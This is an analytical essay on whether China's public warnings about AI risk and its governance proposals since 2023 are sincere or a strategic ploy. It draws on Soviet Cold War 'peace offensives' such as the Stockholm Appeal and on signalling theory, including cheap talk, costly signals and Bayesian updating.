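# Is China's AI safety diplomacy a ploy? Present suspicions and the Cold War record of peace offensives

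## Background on peace offensives and China's AI safety statements

A peace offensive is a public campaign of peace or disarmament proposals that critics regard as a means of weakening a rival. Western officials and journalists used the term mainly during the Cold War, to describe Soviet disarmament campaigns. Since 2023 the Chinese government has publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, proposed international rules for it and endorsed joint declarations with Western states. Some American critics think it does so to slow the United States down or to gain access to American technology, much as earlier critics thought Moscow promoted disarmament to keep the West from arming.

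Soviet officials called their campaigns the "struggle for peace". "Peace offensive" is the Western term, and a writer who uses it is already judging the motive. But the term does not settle whether any particular offer was genuine. Western skeptics applied it in the 1980s to the proposals of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and some of those proposals led to the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

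### Where the label came from

Allied newspapers used the phrase "peace offensive" for German peace feelers during the First World War, and by 1951 it was a familiar way to describe Soviet diplomacy. *Soviet's "Peace Offensive"* (1951), a dispatch from Washington that July, reported that US government experts in Soviet tactics believed the Kremlin hoped shows of friendliness would bring a "slow-down" or disruption of Western efforts to build up strength. They thought one aim was to delay or discredit the peace treaty with Japan, due to be signed in San Francisco in September. The treaty was signed on schedule, but the Soviet Union did not sign it.

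Two years later the CIA used the label as the heading of an intelligence brief, its *Outline* (1953) of "The Soviet Peace Offensive". The brief started from the change in Soviet tactics since Stalin's death that March and treated strategic objectives separately. Skeptics have relied on that distinction ever since, because it lets them accept that a rival's behavior has softened without conceding anything about its aims. Historians have also adopted the term, as in the Kennan Institute's *When the Cold War Did Not End* (2000), a paper on the 1953 campaign and the American response.

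Four Soviet campaigns matter most for the comparison with China:

- 1950: the Stockholm Appeal, a worldwide petition against atomic weapons that the Soviet-backed peace movement launched.
- 1952–53: Stalin's offer of a united, neutral Germany, then the conciliatory turn of his successors.
- Early 1980s: the campaign against NATO's plan to station new American missiles in Western Europe.
- 1985–88: Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests, his plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and the troop cuts he announced at the United Nations.

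The early peace campaigns combined statements by a leader, a sponsored organization and a controlled press. In February 1951, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images, Stalin gave the party newspaper *Pravda* an interview on the Soviet Union's "peaceful politics" four days before the Soviet-sponsored World Peace Council met in Berlin. Soviet-controlled newspapers praised the interview for nearly a week, while the British Foreign Office criticized it. According to Santa Clara University's *1950s Propaganda*, the campaign contrasted a peaceful Soviet state with capitalist "warmongers" for foreign readers, and also aimed to influence Soviet citizens living under a harsh post-war settlement. A statement about peace can therefore help a government at home even if no foreigner believes it.

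Hostile accounts trace peace offensives further back. In his 1982 essay *The Peace Movement and the USSR*, held in the Bukovsky Archive, the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky called the struggle for peace a cornerstone of Soviet foreign policy and traced it to the Bolshevik slogans of the First World War. He thought the Bolsheviks probably understood from the start how powerful a weapon the universal craving for peace would be. Bukovsky was arguing against the anti-missile protests of the time.

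### China's statements on AI since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Export controls here are US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington introduced the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised them several times.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and loss of control, and "AI security" for protection against hackers, spies and hostile states. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either or both, and in domestic politics the word also covers the security of Communist Party rule. Because a translator has to pick one English word, an American reader can mistake a remark about foreign interference for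 a warning about losing control of AI, or the other way round.

President Xi Jinping combined these meanings in one sentence of his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to strengthen "the line of security", prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. He also spoke directly of the need to "forestall loss of control", so the translation leaves little doubt here that he meant the danger Western researchers write about.

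The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race toward superintelligent AI. MIRI compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to talk, so it is useful for dates and wording but a poor guide to how much these statements matter in Chinese policy as a whole. It also mixes statements by officials with statements by academics. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, has signed open letters on AI risk as an individual scientist. Zhang Jun, the ambassador who spoke for the government in the Council in July 2023, used milder terms, though he wanted mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

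Direct talks with Washington have been much rarer than speeches. The two governments held one AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to an agreement to resume talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Foreign Ministry's confirmation on May 19. Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the terms listed in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

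| Date | Chinese act | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Foreign Ministry publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative | MIRI |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, as does the United States | MIRI |
| May 2024 | Chinese and US officials hold their first AI dialogue | AI Safety in China |
| November 2024 | Xi and President Joe Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons | MIRI |
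| January 2025 | Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warns at Davos against "reckless competition" in AI | MIRI |
| By June 2025 | China has its own AI safety institute, CnAISDA | MIRI |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang calls for a global governance framework; the Foreign Ministry publishes an action plan | MIRI |
| May 2026 | Xi and Trump agree in Beijing to open an AI dialogue | Xinhua |
| July 2026 | Xi warns of loss of control at the Shanghai conference | MIRI |
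| September 2026 | Xi and Trump agree in Washington to establish the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

Nearly all of these acts are statements, and none commits China to limiting how its companies train or release AI models. The agreement on nuclear weapons comes closest to a restraint, but it covers only one military use.

Beijing has also been readier than Washington to announce results. After the May summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had announced an AI dialogue while the United States had issued no similar statement. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, did call the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's main achievements, but he described their purpose as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, a narrower agenda than loss of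 control. In September both governments confirmed the incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but there was no major breakthrough. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The Chinese ministry's list gave November 2026 as the date of the next exchange.

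### Who is ahead at the end of 2026

The United States leads in AI, and most estimates put China six to nine months behind. This matters to the dispute because a country that is behind has different reasons to want a slowdown or a negotiation than one that is ahead.

In November 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The research group behind the index, Epoch AI, also found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every frontier model was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

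Later estimates fall close to that average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, performed as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months, partly because of export controls.

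It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. CAISI sees it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites independent measurements in which it has stayed roughly constant, and suggests that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. The Chinese state press has an agenda too. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. That figure can be accurate even if Chinese models are many months behind, because when several models score near the top of a test, half a year of progress may move the result by only a few points. A short lag in time can also accompany a large gap in scores. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on December 4 that this new Chinese model took 93 days to reach a level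 previously associated with a closed American one, but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

Over a longer period, China has clearly gained ground. The German broadcaster DW said in August that it had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind.

### Four charges against China

American critics often run together four claims about what China is doing, and the evidence for one may be no help with another.

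The first claim is that China's proposals would bind the United States more than China, because a common ceiling on the most capable systems would most constrain the country about to reach it. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, makes a conditional version of this argument. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, he argues that if Beijing saw a wide and fast-growing American lead, it would probably consider talks that put even modest limits on US AI to be in its national interest. McGuire welcomes that prospect and wants Washington to tighten export controls, extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and then negotiate. He expects China to refuse any meaningful limit at the present gap because it still hopes to catch up. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the charge, which is that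 China already wants everybody to slow down.

Another charge is that China tries to influence American opinion by encouraging people in the United States who already want AI restrained. The best-developed version of this charge is still the one made against the Soviet Union. *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982) attributed the fall in European support for NATO's missiles "in great part" to Soviet disarmament propaganda, which it traced to organizations mostly controlled by the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee. Applying the charge to China requires evidence that a campaign exists and that it has affected American opinion, and Chinese speeches that happen to agree with American protesters don't show either.

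McGuire most plainly makes the third claim, that China uses talks to gain time and technology. He thinks Beijing sees AI safety dialogues as a chance to get more of the technology it needs to catch up. His main evidence is the 2024 meeting, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. He expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year. If that is right, the motive is easy to believe, but China could want the controls lifted and also fear AI.

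The last claim is that China signs agreements it doesn't keep. McGuire calls its record on arms control commitments poor and thinks it would be unlikely to comply with an AI agreement, which he believes nobody could verify anyway. Cheating would make the first charge worse, since the agreement would constrain only the side that complied. The claim also fits poorly with his prediction that China will refuse serious limits, because a government that intended to cheat would have less reason to object to the terms. McGuire presents cheating as what would happen if China signed after all.

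Chinese commentators are also suspicious of American motives. Some say Washington wanted AI talks because it fears losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in AI Safety in China, warns that China will not be drawn into risk-assessment and compliance rules that the United States alone defines.

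## What a rival's statement of fear can and cannot reveal

In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned the Shanghai conference about losing control of AI. A leader who was badly frightened of AI could have given the same speech as one who only wanted American companies to slow down. The speech was a professed fear, meaning a state's public statement that it dreads a catastrophe, whether or not its leaders believe it. Economists call such statements cheap talk because a liar can make them as easily as an honest person. Between rivals, the theory of cheap talk comes close to supporting the usual advice to ignore such statements.

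### When words carry information

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). A sender knows something, a receiver has to act on the sender's report, and the result matters to both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reports only a broad category that the truth falls into. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

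A made-up example shows why. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Beijing knows the true figure. Washington wants to match its precautions to the danger. Beijing wants American precautions to be 0.1 higher than that, because the extra caution helps China catch up. Beijing can't credibly report an exact figure, since Washington would expect exaggeration and discount the report. But it can credibly say "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for those above. Washington then sets its precautions at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, Beijing would like precautions of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so either message serves it equally well. At any other value, it does better with the honest message. If Beijing instead wanted precautions 0.25 higher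 than the danger, even these vague messages would lose their credibility, and Washington would learn nothing.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything when the two sides' interests coincide, but listening gains the receiver nothing when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The United States and China are between these extremes. Losing control of AI would hurt both, but each would prefer that the other slow down. A Chinese warning about a danger to everyone could therefore carry some information, while a Chinese opinion on how far American companies should hold back carries hardly any.

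Private talk sometimes reveals more than the theory predicts. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) describes a case in which imperial Germany gave Russia noncommittal answers through diplomatic channels. Russian leaders concluded that Germany was more likely to fight for Austria, and perhaps less likely to support Russian aims in general, though Germany had spent nothing and staked no public reputation. The answers may have been informative because they put Russian goodwill at risk, which a friendly state doesn't do lightly. China's public warnings about AI carry little such risk, because most foreign audiences welcome them. A private admission by Chinese officials that one of their own laboratories had lost control of a model would be harder to dismiss, because it would embarrass Beijing and expose a weakness.

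In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, which are better evidence. Snyder's profile *Robert Jervis* explains that a state can send signals "on the cheap", while indices are too hard to fake or too much a part of what the state is. A speech is a signal, while a government's research spending and its orders to companies are closer to indices. Snyder equates the pair with today's "cheap talk" and "costly signals", though an index need not be a message at all. If a Chinese ministry quietly told a laboratory to stop a dangerous experiment, an American who found out would learn something Beijing never meant to communicate. Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices, so even this evidence is weaker once the state knows who is watching.

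### Acts that a pretender would find too expensive

A costly signal is an act that a state pursuing a ploy would lose too much by copying. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to send one. He can tie his hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish him for breaking, or sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilizing troops. In the model's equilibria, leaders don't bluff with either kind of signal.

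Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to joining international bodies, which may commit a state or serve as a costly signal. China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration did little to commit the country or to send a costly signal. China gave up nothing by signing, and it is hard to say what would violate the declaration, since it set no limits on anyone's AI systems.

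Fearon's leaders mostly want to show that they will fight. A state that wants to show it is harmless has a different problem, which Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, took up. His central result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The gesture has to be cheap enough for a state that seeks security and too dear for one that seeks advantage. If B is what a state gains when its rival believes it, the condition is:

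**cost to a security-seeker < B < cost to an advantage-seeker**

Where the two kinds of state would gain different amounts from being believed, each cost has to be compared with that state's own gain.

The same cooperative gesture is a greater sacrifice for a state seeking advantage than for one acting only out of fear. Both lose equally if they cooperate and the rival takes advantage, but only the advantage-seeker also gives up the profit it would have made by cheating.

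*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's model with payoffs that can be used to calculate the range. Two states meet twice, and each time each state chooses to cooperate or defect. If both defect, both get 0. A state that cooperates while the other defects loses 1. A security-seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting while the other cooperates, and for an advantage-seeker these two payoffs are reversed. The stakes of the first meeting are α times those of the second, and t is the probability each state gives to the other being a security-seeker.

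Take the advantage-seeker first. If it defects at once, it can expect 2αt, and then nothing, because its rival now knows what it is. If it pretends to be friendly, it can expect α(2t − 1) from the first meeting and 2t from the second, when it exploits a trusting partner. Defecting at once is better when α is greater than 2t. The security-seeker can expect α(3t − 1) + 2t if it cooperates and αt if it defects, so it will take the risk as long as α(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. When trust is below one half, the gesture separates the two kinds of state if:

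**2t < α < 2t / (1 − 2t)**

With trust at 30 percent, the first meeting has to matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. With trust at 10 percent, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25, so very distrustful states have to begin with something small and get its size almost exactly right. But some first step would always work, which is why Kydd thought that genuine security-seekers could reassure each other however suspicious they were at the start. He applied the theory to Gorbachev's unilateral acts.

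Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game for money. They told each player his own type but only the odds on his partner's. The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. Players with friendly payoffs made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Players also trusted a cooperative move more when it was riskier to make.

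The players didn't trust the gesture enough, though. Even with high initial trust and the best choice of stakes, pairs of friendly players both cooperated in the second round only 54 percent of the time. With low initial trust and middling stakes, they failed to both cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time. The players were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may reason better. The results are still a reason not to assume that a well-chosen gesture will be enough.

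### How far a speech should move a skeptic

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to a belief:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Chinese leaders really fear losing control of AI, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. She thinks leaders who had this fear would give a speech like Xi's 88 percent of the time, and leaders who didn't would give one 80 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.1, so the speech raises her odds to 0.47 and her estimate from 30 percent to 32 percent.

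Now suppose China makes a large sacrifice, such as holding back its best model for a year until it passes safety tests. The official thinks frightened leaders would do this 40 percent of the time and unfrightened ones 10 percent. The ratio is 4, so the odds that the leaders are frightened rise to 1.71, and her estimate of the probability rises from 30 percent to 63 percent.

If China does nothing of the kind, she should lower her estimate, but only to 22 percent. Rivalry gives frightened governments a reason to keep going, and by her own figures most of them wouldn't do it either.

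Ten independent speeches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would together raise a probability of 30 percent to 53 percent. Chinese speeches on AI would raise it much less because they aren't independent. Once a government has adopted a line, its officials will repeat it whatever they believe, so the tenth speech adds almost nothing to the first.

Officials don't update their beliefs this neatly. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how American and British governments judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. She argues that leaders often rely on their own expectations and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes overlook costly signals. Hawks are especially likely to dismiss a reassuring act as deception or economic necessity. At the extreme, an official with a bad-faith model of a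 rival counts even friendly acts as evidence of hostility, which amounts to a likelihood ratio below 1.

### Why "sincere or ploy?" is a poor question

The official in the example was asking only whether the fear was real. Americans debating China often also ask whether Beijing is using the fear to gain something. These are separate questions whose answers can combine in four ways, but the debaters often treat a yes to one as a no to the other.

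| | China uses the fear for advantage | China does not use it for advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The fear is real** | *Frightened opportunist.* Restrains its own laboratories, and also asks for chips or for limits that fall mainly on the United States | *Plain warning.* Restrains its own laboratories, and accepts safety measures that bring it nothing else |
| **The fear is not real** | *Ploy.* Asks for chips or American limits, and restrains itself only where foreigners can see | *Routine.* Repeats what other governments say at summits, asks for little and changes little |

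To tell the top row from the bottom, an observer needs to find China giving up advantages for safety in ways that make sense only if the danger is real. Restraint would be especially good evidence if Beijing didn't advertise it, or if it continued after Washington refused to match it. China's domestic rules matter for this reason, although a government may want control over AI companies for purposes unrelated to catastrophe.

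To tell the left column from the right, we can look at what Beijing asks for. One test is whether it ties safety talks to export controls. Another is whether it would accept an incident hotline or a shared testing method that brought it no chips and slowed no American company. McGuire's report that Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls at the 2024 talks is evidence for the left column, but it doesn't help to choose between the two cells in that column, and American critics tend to pick one too quickly.

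Which of those cells a government belongs in affects whether it has reason to keep an agreement. A frightened opportunist will bargain hard, but it has its own reasons to keep an agreement that reduces the danger, while a government running a pure ploy has none after it gets what it wanted.

A government can also occupy several cells at once. A science adviser may be terrified while the trade ministry sees an opportunity and the diplomats just read out the approved text. A change of personnel may also make a correct answer out of date.

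### Costly signals in AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in a 2023 study, *Decoding Intentions*, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples of four mechanisms from earlier scholarship, Fearon's two and two that the political scientist Kai Quek set out in 2021.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI |
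|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

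CSET's three case studies covered military AI, governments' promises to build AI on democratic values, and private companies' release of large language models. CSET warned that signals can go wrong in each. For example, American talk of democratic AI may strain relations with partners who don't share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. A firm and its government may also send contradictory messages, and a foreign official may not know which to believe.

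A government ties its hands only when it makes a promise specific enough to break and an audience can punish the breach. By this list, China's policy statements and its backing of international texts since 2023 look like tying hands, but "AI should remain under human control" is not that specific, and the Chinese public has few means of punishing its leaders for ignoring it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is more pessimistic about some of these mechanisms. It examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their model, sunk costs fail completely as a signal of restraint. Let m be what a state gives up to make the gesture, c its loss from a preventive war, and V the value it places on later domination. A restrained state will make the gesture to avoid the war as long as m is less than c. An aggressive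 state will make it as long as m is less than c + V, because it also expects to dominate afterwards. The aggressive state will therefore make any gesture that the restrained state would.

Kydd's result differs because a pretender in his model has to pass up a chance to exploit its rival now, whereas a state that merely spends money does not. Patell and Guest were writing about the leading country, but their lesson also applies to China. If Beijing thought that an American pause would win it the race, it would happily pay for conferences and safety institutes. Delaying its own best models would be more convincing, because China would then give up some of the advantage a ploy is supposed to win.

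In Patell and Guest's model, tying hands can work only if a state would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that great a loss, and a state that had come to dominate the others might no longer care what they thought of it. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. A country could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its word. They admit that this is far outside normal security policy, but they think less may be enough in practice, because a rival that is unsure whether domination is possible, or whether anyone intends it, needs less reassurance.

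All of this assumes that the other side can see the sacrifice, and AI restraint is hard to see. A government can count missiles leaving a base. But Patell and Guest point out that to confirm a rival is holding back in AI, a government would have to know what the rival's declared systems can do and that there are no undeclared ones. Checking for hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the rival's country.

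In the invented example, the official gave unfrightened leaders a 10 percent chance of really holding back their best model. Suppose there is a further 20 percent chance that they would announce a delay but use the model in secret, and that she couldn't tell the difference. She would then see an apparent delay 30 percent of the time from unfrightened leaders and 40 percent of the time from frightened ones. The ratio drops from 4 to 1.33, and her estimate rises only to 36 percent instead of 63. The apparent delay loses most of its value as evidence of fear, even though a government that really holds back its model gives up just as much as before.

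Better inspection could recover some of that value. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers and add a facility, checked by both sides, for running computations without exposing either side's secrets. The prospects are much worse for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

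## Public proposals that cost the rival more than the proposer

A government gives up nothing by issuing a warning. A proposal is easier to judge because outsiders can work out what each side would give up under it. American critics suspect a maneuver in which the weaker country publicly proposes a ban on something the stronger one leads in, and the rest of the world applauds. The stronger country must then either agree and give up more than the proposer does, or refuse and look warlike.

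If an agreement would hurt the rival more than the proposer, the proposer can benefit whether or not the rival accepts. Acceptance improves the proposer's position relative to the rival by the difference between their losses, and refusal can bring the proposer goodwill from other countries. But that goodwill depends on those countries blaming the rival for refusing, and they may not if the rival replies with a reasonable offer of its own.

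A government that doesn't want its proposal accepted can write it so that the other side will refuse. The political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee described this tactic in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). The government combines one term that the other side cannot accept with several that the public will like. When the other side rejects the package, the government accuses it of opposing disarmament altogether. Spanier and Nogee called the unacceptable term the joker, and they found jokers in American plans as well as Soviet ones. Critics saw one in Nikita Khrushchev's 1959 plan for complete disarmament in four years, which delayed full inspection until the end.

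A government may propose a ban it would benefit from and hope its rival accepts, or it may insert a "joker" clause, a term meant to be unacceptable to the rival, and hope for a refusal. Anyone who accuses Beijing of such a maneuver should be able to say whether it wants its proposal accepted or refused.

### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 the leaders of the Soviet-backed peace movement, which became the World Peace Council that November, met in Stockholm and called on everyone of good will to sign a four-sentence petition. Its signers demanded that atomic weapons be outlawed as "instruments of aggression and mass murder of peoples", with strict international control to enforce the ban. They declared that any government that used the weapons first would be committing a crime against humanity and should be treated as a war criminal. According to Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned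 Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, the drafters carefully avoided anti-capitalist language, so a person could sign without any sympathy for communism.

The United States had 369 strategic nuclear weapons in 1950, according to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, though other counts are nearer 300. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only in August 1949 and probably had no more than a handful. A ban would have removed hundreds of American weapons but very few Soviet ones, and left the large Soviet army in Europe untouched.

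Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner against nuclear war, saw the same problem five years later. In an unpublished note that Bone quotes, he wrote that renouncing nuclear weapons would be "a very important military gain to the Russians", who had more men and were closer to Western Europe. He could think of only one equal compensation, a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe followed by free elections, and he was sure Moscow would never agree to that. He also thought that, without enforcement, both sides would build the bombs again once a war had started.

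Moscow would have given up little under the other clauses. Western governments relied on atomic weapons to deter an attack by a larger army, so a rule against using them first would mostly have restrained the West. The Soviet Union had already rejected an American plan for control with inspection, so the demand for strict international control was less even-handed than it sounded. The two governments disagreed over the order of steps, with Moscow wanting prohibition before inspection and Washington the reverse. On conventional forces, too, each side favored terms that suited its military needs. Bone reports that the Soviet Union proposed that the major powers each cut by about a third, which would have preserved its advantage in numbers. The West wanted cuts that would reduce that advantage.

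On March 30 the movement's secretary-general, Jean Laffitte, asked the national peace committees for "hundreds of millions of signatures". *Bellicose peace* (Forster 2018), a history of the Chinese part of the campaign, describes how the Paris headquarters sent out signature notebooks, reports of other countries' successes and booklets answering likely objections. The Supreme Soviet endorsed the petition on June 20, five days before North Korea invaded the South.

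The organizers soon claimed 273,470,566 signatures, about one for every eight people alive. The House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive* (1951) lists some of their figures by country.

| Country | Population | Claimed signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 18.5 million | 17.0 million | 92% |
| Poland | 24.5 million | 18.0 million | 73% |
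| Soviet Union | 193 million | 115.3 million | 60% |
| Italy | 46 million | 14.6 million | 32% |
| France | 41.2 million | 12 million | 29% |
| China | 463 million | 44 million | 10% |
| Britain | 50.5 million | 0.79 million | 1.6% |
| United States | 150 million | 1.35 million | 0.9% |
| India | 347 million | 0.13 million | 0.04% |

The East German figure can be right only if young children signed. The committee calculated that 86 percent of the signatures came from Communist-ruled countries, where refusing to sign meant defying the government. It said Polish officials had threatened to bar church-school teachers from teaching if they didn't sign. In China, the Communist Party's Central Committee forbade force but set quotas, which it raised from 30 million signatures in May to 200 million in August. East Germany's own peace committee complained, according to Forster, that the campaign had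 turned into a hunt for record numbers.

Later totals are higher. The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world* repeats the Encyclopaedia Britannica's figure of around 500 million. China could account for much of the difference, since meeting its August quota alone would have brought the total to about 430 million.

About 70 percent of the roughly 38 million signatures from elsewhere came from France and Italy, two American allies with large Communist parties. In India, the biggest country outside both blocs, only about one person in 2,700 signed. Support from third countries, which the maneuver depends on, was therefore very uneven.

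The House committee called the campaign "the most dangerous hoax" that international communism had ever devised. It believed Moscow wanted to strip the United States of its atomic weapons, lull the public into a false sense of security and encourage strikes and espionage in defense industries. It also worried that the petition sheets would give Communists a huge mailing list. The committee was right about who ran the campaign and who would have gained from a ban, but its account of the motive was weaker. It called the Appeal a smokescreen for the Korean War mainly because the petition had come out three months before the invasion. Forster notes that historians still disagree about how willingly Stalin and Mao went into that war.

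The Chinese Communist Party's internal instructions are better evidence of bad faith. In May 1950 the Central Committee told its propagandists to oppose "aggressive war" rather than war in general, and to present the coming conquests of Taiwan and Tibet as contributions to world peace. In one Shanghai district, officials first had to correct their own canvassers, some of whom wondered whether their real objection was that China had no atomic bomb. That October the peace committee merged with the body that ran propaganda for the Korean War. Still, many ordinary signers seem to have been sincere. Forster finds that they signed with some enthusiasm because they did not want war, and that they rejected the dependence on Moscow that came with the official message.

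The Appeal failed to disarm the United States. Gartner puts the American arsenal at 235 weapons in 1949 and 549 in 1951. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed the petition as a propaganda trick. The Justice Department prosecuted W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black scholar who led the American signature drive, for failing to register as a foreign agent, but a judge acquitted him.

The historian Lawrence Wittner concludes, in a passage Bone cites, that the disarmament movements of those years together at most slowed the arms race, and that the Korean War weakened even that effect. The Appeal may also have contributed to the weakening. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements* describes a steep decline among independent disarmament groups, which the public often confused with their Communist-led rivals.

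The campaign earned goodwill, mostly among people already on the Soviet side. Forster thinks the new Chinese government used it to gain standing in the Communist world and to teach its own citizens who their enemies were. In 1954, a year after China had stopped fighting in Korea, the World Peace Council praised China as a fortress of world peace. Dobrenko (2016) argues in *Conspiracy of peace* that the Soviet leadership's motives were above all international.

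### What Beijing asks for

A Stockholm Appeal for AI would forbid anyone to train a model above a level that only American companies had reached, leave inspection vague and brand the first to cross the line an outlaw. The closest proposal came from an American nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The Chinese scientist Yi Zeng signed it, but the Chinese government did not adopt the idea.

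Seven months later the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative. In several clauses on safety, the ministry called for tests and assessments graded by risk, human control of AI, and prudence in military uses. Other clauses are about power between states. The ministry claimed an equal right for every country to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, as well as "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It didn't name the United States, but Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before. The ministry also wanted a larger voice for developing countries and, as MIRI quotes it, discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

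The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about building more AI. It urges countries to expand data centers, computing power and clean electricity, share open-source models and data, and agree on technical standards. Its safety section covers risk assessment, emergency response and the exchange of information about threats. A government trying to persuade the world to slow AI development would have little reason to ask for more computing power, though most of the new capacity China had in mind would be outside the United States.

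On the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely home. In June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). A month later, Xi announced that the organization had been established. He called it an answer to the Global South (the world's poorer countries) and said it would promote AI development and governance. He did not mention any power to inspect laboratories or restrict models.

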